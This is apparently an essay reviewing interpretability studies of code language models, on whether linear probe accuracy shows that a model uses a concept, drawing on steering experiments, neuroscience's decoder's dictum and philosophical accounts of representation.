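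The steering vector is the average difference between the activations before and after such edits, measured at the last token before the prediction. Lucchetti and Guha added it at five adjacent layers on files from other programs, all of which the model had got wrong. The results for the smaller model include:

| Edit | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
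|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Removed annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Renamed variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

The comparison with random vectors matters because almost any disturbance can push a model off a wrong answer. After types were renamed, steering restored nine times as many Python predictions as a random vector did. The advantage was small after variables were renamed, and for TypeScript it could be due to chance. The test includes only wrong predictions, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones the same vector would make wrong.

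A vector from TypeScript files restored 85% of the Python predictions after types were renamed, nearly as many as the Python vector. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a mechanism for predicting types that works across languages. The same vector leads to `str` in one file and `int` in another, so it doesn't stand for any one type. They think it steers the model back to the task of predicting a type. The experiment is good evidence that steering can restore a computation about types, but it doesn't show where the model stores the information that a variable is an integer.

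Gorgone and Carcassi probed for that same information and found that it too carries over between languages. In SantaCoder, a probe trained on Python without annotations could identify the types of function arguments in Java with a selectivity of 73, out of a possible 87.5. In CodeLlama, the selectivity was 47. They did not run any interventions, and they say that their probes can't prove a causal role. Steering along their probe directions and checking whether the model picks the function for the new type would connect the two lines of work.

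### Steering towards correct code

The gap between probing and steering results is widest for a different property, whether a generated program is correct. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents (2026)* reports that linear probes can predict such properties from coding agents' hidden states, but leaves steering to future work. Two other papers report both probing and steering experiments.

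Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion models, which write code by filling in partly masked text over several passes. In DiffuCoder-7B, a probe direction from the average failing attempt to the average passing one ranked attempts at the same problem with an AUC of 0.842, but they used only 19 problems and chose the best layer on the same data. Surface style can't explain all of the probe's success, because the AUC was still 0.67 to 0.69 on pairs of programs that differed by a small edit, such as `<=` in place of `<`. But scores based on the model's own confidence did about as well as the probe on the main task. In a Qwen2.5-Coder model, confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.703 against 0.677.

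If the model used this direction to write correct code, pushing it towards "passing" should have improved the programs:

| Intervention on DiffuCoder | Share of programs that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards "passing" | 38.8% |
| Towards "failing" | 29.8% |

A second experiment with 30 tasks gave similar results. The model solved 15 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards "passing" and 5 when steered towards "failing". The direction clearly affects the output more than a random one does, but only by making the code worse.

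*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* reports a similar imbalance. Some autoencoder directions detected incorrect code reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms. Steering with different directions chosen for that purpose fixed 4.04% of cases and corrupted 14.66%.

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict on correctness is too coarse to repair a program. One program fails because of a wrong boundary condition and another because it never updates a variable, and a direction averaged over all failures doesn't contain either repair. Later layers may also compensate for the change. The first explanation applies less to Wilam's concepts, because grammar restricts what can follow `for` in a loop far more than the word "correct" restricts a program. Steering along his `For` direction at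 that token would therefore be more likely to produce a clear result.

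## Whether decodability is a reason to expect use

Wilam did not intervene along his probe directions, so anyone who concludes from the probe accuracies that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B uses these 24 concepts is making an inference. Step by step, it runs:

1. The probe generalises to new code.
2. What it detects is the concept.
3. Later layers can read whatever a linear probe can read.
4. Training would not preserve information that has no function.
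5. So the model uses the concept.

Neuroscientists make a similar inference when a classifier can tell from a brain scan what a person is looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that a classifier's ability to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false, and some of their reasons apply to code models too.

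### What the probe detects

A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a probe that does well on it may do worse on other code. This is a problem for the first premise even with a subject like grammar, where the premise looks safest. A for loop has the same syntax in every Python file, so a probe that has found the syntax should work on files it has never seen. But Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained a probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered a medical question correctly, and its AUC was 0.716 on held-out answers from the training collection but only 0.610 on a separate test set. Liu attributes most of the drop to a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model's answers less random. If a change like that can roughly halve a probe's advantage over guessing, a change from scripted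 snippets to real files could also make a probe less accurate.

The checker prompts support the second premise because they contain the same keyword as the concept prompts, which rules out the most obvious alternative, that the probe detects the keyword. But other surface cues in the text remain, and Ritchie and colleagues describe a case where a classifier may decode a feature without using the brain's code for it, even though that code exists. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to the orientation of edges, and those with similar preferences lie together in columns about 2 mm across. The scanner averages over blocks larger than that, which should blur the columns, yet linear classifiers can still decode orientation from the scans. There are several competing explanations, and in some of them the classifier relies on large-scale biases in the map of the visual field or on the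 edges of the stimulus, without access to the columns.

In the same way, Qwen could use the concept of a for loop while the probe detects line breaks. Statement 5 would then be true, but the probe would not be evidence for it, and the probe's direction would not help us find where the model uses the concept.

Even very high accuracy doesn't settle whether the information is used. In one brain scanning study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from visual area V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion.

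Brain scans measure neural activity indirectly and blur it, whereas a recorded activation is the exact vector that the code model computed. A probe's accuracy therefore can't come from scanner artifacts, though it can still come from quirks of the prompts.

### Whether later layers can read it

Each unit in a later MLP block starts by computing a weighted sum of the coordinates it receives (after rescaling, in Qwen), as a linear probe does. If a unit's weights matched the probe's, it could respond to the concept in a single step. Neuroscientists have used the same argument for linear classifiers, since one neuron could in principle perform the same classification.

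The argument needs a qualification for Wilam's probes, because they very probably received MLP outputs, while later layers receive the sum of that output and the rest of the residual stream. Suppose an MLP output has a component of +1 along the probe direction for loops and −1 for comments, and the stream already has −1 for loops and +1 for comments. A probe on the MLP output would be perfect, but the components would cancel in the sum, leaving the next layer's input with no component along that direction.

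A theory from February 2026 makes a stronger claim about linear readability. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers forces some features into a linearly readable form. They assume that:

- every layer adds its output to the residual stream;
- the maps that determine what an attention head copies between positions are linear, as is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores;
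- the model applies the same parameters at every position;
- the token scores are a linear function of the final vector.

They call a feature f communicable if the same value of it occurs in different contexts and a linear function can recover it from the output of one of these linear maps. For a map W and the hidden state h(c) in context c, there must be a vector φ such that

φ·(W h(c)) = g(f(c)) for every context c

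where g assigns a number to each value of the feature, say 1 for a loop and −1 for a comment. Their theorem states that the part of h(c) relevant to the feature then lies in a subspace that is the same in all contexts. The core of the proof is short. Let w = Wᵀφ, so that w·h(c) = g(f(c)). Two contexts with the same value of f must have the same component along w, and they can differ only at right angles to it. For a feature with two values, a single direction is enough.

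The theorem helps to explain why linear probes work so often, but it gives little support for inferring use from decodability, because its definition of a communicable feature already includes linear decodability. The definition is also very permissive for the unembedding matrix. Qwen's vocabulary has over 151,000 tokens and its vectors have only 3,584 coordinates, so the matrix almost certainly has full rank. If it does, a suitable φ exists for any direction w, and every feature that a linear function recovers exactly from the final vector counts as communicable, even if it has a negligible effect on the predictions.

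The assumptions are also approximations. Llama and Qwen models apply a nonlinear rescaling to the final vector before the unembedding. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features may behave differently when they work through nonlinear gating, such as the comparison that determines which tokens an attention head attends to.

In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs the number embeddings happened to form a circle, and the probe succeeded in those runs too. A model can therefore use information that a linear probe fails to find. The MLP blocks inside Qwen also process hidden states nonlinearly, so a failed probe would not prove that the model does not use a concept.

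The third premise is roughly right about what is possible in the residual stream. But inferring that the model uses the information also requires a reason to think later layers do read it, and that reason has to come from the fourth premise.

### Whether training keeps only useful information

Saurez and colleagues argue that because a model has far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, features have to share directions, and features that are active together interfere with each other. Useless information would add to this interference, so training should tend to remove it. Ravichander and colleagues found that smaller networks retained less information about an irrelevant letter, which fits this argument. Grammatical information is also obviously useful for predicting code.

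But removing information also takes some pressure from training. If the output doesn't depend on a direction, the loss has zero gradient with respect to anything the model writes along it. Training then neither strengthens nor erases that information, except through side effects such as a penalty on large weights. Pimentel and colleagues' result, that contextual vectors hold as much information about a property as the sentence itself, applies to every property of the sentence, useful or not. So we don't need to assume that a model uses information to explain why it is there.

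Information can also be a by-product of other computations. Suppose a code model tracks three things at the keyword:

- s = 1 inside a string, which helps to predict the closing quotation mark;
- c = 1 in a comment, which makes English words more likely;
- n = 1 inside a longer name, which makes an underscore or another piece of the name more likely.

Exactly one of the three features s, c and n is 1 in each of Wilam's five checker categories, and all three are 0 at a real keyword. If this information reaches the last token, a probe with the score 0.5 − s − c − n labels every prompt correctly. The model uses each of the three features, but it doesn't have to compute their sum or contain a category for loops, because the probe forms that category by combining the features.

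Researchers could test this explanation with the released weights. If it is right, the same three features would separate `Import` or `Assert` from their checkers, so a probe trained on `For` should also work on the prompts for those concepts. If that probe fails while the probes for `Import` and `Assert` succeed, the probes depend on something more specific to each construct.

Networks with random weights are a more direct counterexample. Voita and Titov decoded parts of speech from them, although no training had given that information a function. The premise is more plausible if it concerns only what training adds, because training is unlikely to produce a complicated feature that brings no benefit. Evidence for this version would be probe accuracy well above what a probe can reach from the text alone or from an untrained copy of the model.

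### Whether accessibility predicts steering

If models usually used the information that can be decoded from them, decodability should predict where interventions succeed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, April 2026) tested a related idea, using a measure that needs no trained probe. The measure relies on the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last. Billa defines a concept's linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is the correct answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of".

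He then subtracted the average activation for other prompts from the average for prompts with a chosen answer, steered along the difference, and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. He compared 24 concepts in five models, with two possible answers per concept and about 22 items per answer. The rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the concepts in the same order. Within a concept, accessibility also predicted which layers to steer, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.92.

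Part of the first correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays at 0.84 or above in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gender was one exception to the pattern. Its accessibility was 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the word's starting probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase.

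The accuracy of trained probes did not predict where steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression was over 93% accurate at every layer from 0 to 25, much like Wilam's flat curve, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. For the five concept families that Billa studied layer by layer, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. He concludes that steering depends on whether a concept lines up with the model's output matrix, and that it is not enough for some direction to separate the concept.

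The correlations are partly expected, because both measures concern the same output tokens. The logit lens shows whether the output matrix would already produce the answer, and steering counts as a success if it makes that answer more likely. The failure at early layers does not show that the model ignores what those layers contain, because Gemma answered 60% to 78% of the prompts in the five families correctly, and its later layers had to compute those answers from what the earlier ones passed on.

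Liu's medical study from May 2026 examined a kind of failure he calls overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but goes wrong in one of its long chains of reasoning. A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy. Always giving the more common label would have scored 66.7%, so the signal was real but weak. Liu then tried to correct the failures with 29 versions of linear steering on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy, and steering along a direction shared by several kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 percentage points.

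Erasing the overthinking direction also did harm, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore affects the model's accuracy, but perhaps because it overlaps with the computation of correct answers. A small nonlinear network that learned how to change the activations improved accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that using one fixed direction for all questions is part of the problem.

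A probe this weak can't show what to expect from one with 98% accuracy. Steering did no better with a stronger probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. The gain there was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Liu also cites a study of clinical triage in which a probe for hazards had an AUC of 98%, but four kinds of intervention failed to exploit it. The failure in Liu's own study was predictable by Billa's measure, because the logit lens separated the same two classes with only 58.6% accuracy.

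The two studies are more compatible than their headline results suggest. Accessibility through the model's own output matrix helps predict how well steering works, at least for one-token answers, and is a much better predictor than a trained probe's accuracy.

### How much the accuracy should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how evidence can favour a conclusion without making it likely. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that a model uses a concept at a given layer. Suppose also that near-perfect probe accuracy is 95% likely if the model uses the concept there and 60% likely if it doesn't, since surface cues and by-products can produce it too. After seeing the accuracy, the probability of use is

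0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 = 0.40

The result is only weak evidence of use, because it was likely whether or not the model uses the information. The table applies the same 30% starting probability to other possible findings, each considered separately.

| Finding | Likelihood if used | Likelihood if not used | Probability of use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary prompts | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
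| Lower accuracy on ordinary prompts | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Near-perfect accuracy on minimal pairs | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Swapping along the direction changes predictions as the concept implies | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

On these figures, a probe that fell short of near-perfect accuracy would have been far more informative than a successful one. But this assumes that near-perfect accuracy is 95% likely when the model uses the concept, and the modular-division experiment is a reason to doubt that. If it were only 80% likely, a probe that fell short would lower the probability of use to 18% instead of 5%.

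The final probability depends heavily on the starting one. Someone who finds it obvious that a code model needs grammar might start at 80%, and the probe result would raise that to 86%. Most of their confidence would still come from what they already believed about predicting code.

The accuracies from the 28 layers are not independent evidence, so applying the rule once for each layer would also be a mistake. It would raise 30% to more than 99.99%.

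### What it takes to represent a concept

People often state the conclusion as "the model represents for loops". Whether probe accuracy supports this claim depends on what they mean by "represent".

Ritchie and colleagues use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

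Probe accuracy bears directly only on Harding's first criterion. The third suggests a further test. Suppose a keyword appears in a long triple-quoted string and the probe wrongly detects a loop. If the activations misrepresent the text as a loop, the model should also predict the next token as it would in a real loop. If the model predicts ordinary text instead, the error is in the probe.

Even that match would not show that the information is used, because information can predict behaviour without guiding it. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a brain region may carry information that the brain does not use but that reliably correlates with information it does use.

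*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition as Harding and a condition closely related to use, but it objects to tying representation to a particular task because this makes explanations less general. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success in a narrow domain. The dispute over tasks matters for code models. On Harding's account, Qwen might represent a loop for predicting the variable after `for` but not for predicting what follows a finished snippet, and Wilam took his activations at the end of the snippet.

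Others require less for a property to count as represented. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who count a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a philosophical tradition in which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. On such a view, probes are direct evidence of representation, and language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

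Under this weaker reading, held-out accuracies of 98% would show that Qwen represents the difference between Wilam's two sets of prompts. But representations would then be very common. A network with random weights would have them, and so would a model that encodes the number of vowels in a sentence and never uses it. The weaker reading is a legitimate choice of words as long as nobody uses it to predict what the model will do when the representation changes.

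### Purposes for which decodability is enough

A probe used only as a detector can be judged by its errors on the inputs it will receive, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. The probe can even rely on a surface cue, as long as the cue remains reliable. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trained probes on a language model's hidden states to detect vulnerable code. In three tests, the linear probe scored 69%, 79% and 82% when the prompt included worked examples, and 66%, 68% and 75% when the model received only the code.

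Those errors depend on how common vulnerabilities are. Suppose a better probe is 98% accurate on both vulnerable and safe functions, and 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable. It would flag 98 vulnerable functions and 198 safe ones, so about two out of three warnings would be false. A test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions would not reveal this. The probe's accuracy also depends on new code staying similar to the training data, which is doubtful if programmers or attackers learn to avoid whatever the probe responds to.

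Probes can also flag likely failures before or after a model produces an answer. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trained probes on the last token of a prompt to predict whether the generated code would work and be secure. In Liu's study, steering failed, but the probe for correct answers was still useful. When the system answered only the 60% of test questions on which the probe was most confident, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

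*LPASS* used the accuracy of probes at each layer to help decide how many of a model's last layers to remove before training it to detect vulnerabilities. The probes predicted the complexity of C or C++ code, measured for example by the number of independent paths through it. (*LPASS* calls them linear probes but implements them as small multi-layer networks.) Removing 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18 left detection quality nearly unchanged, and in some tests improved it. The choice of layers didn't depend on whether either model used the complexity of the code, because the shortened models could be tested directly on the task.
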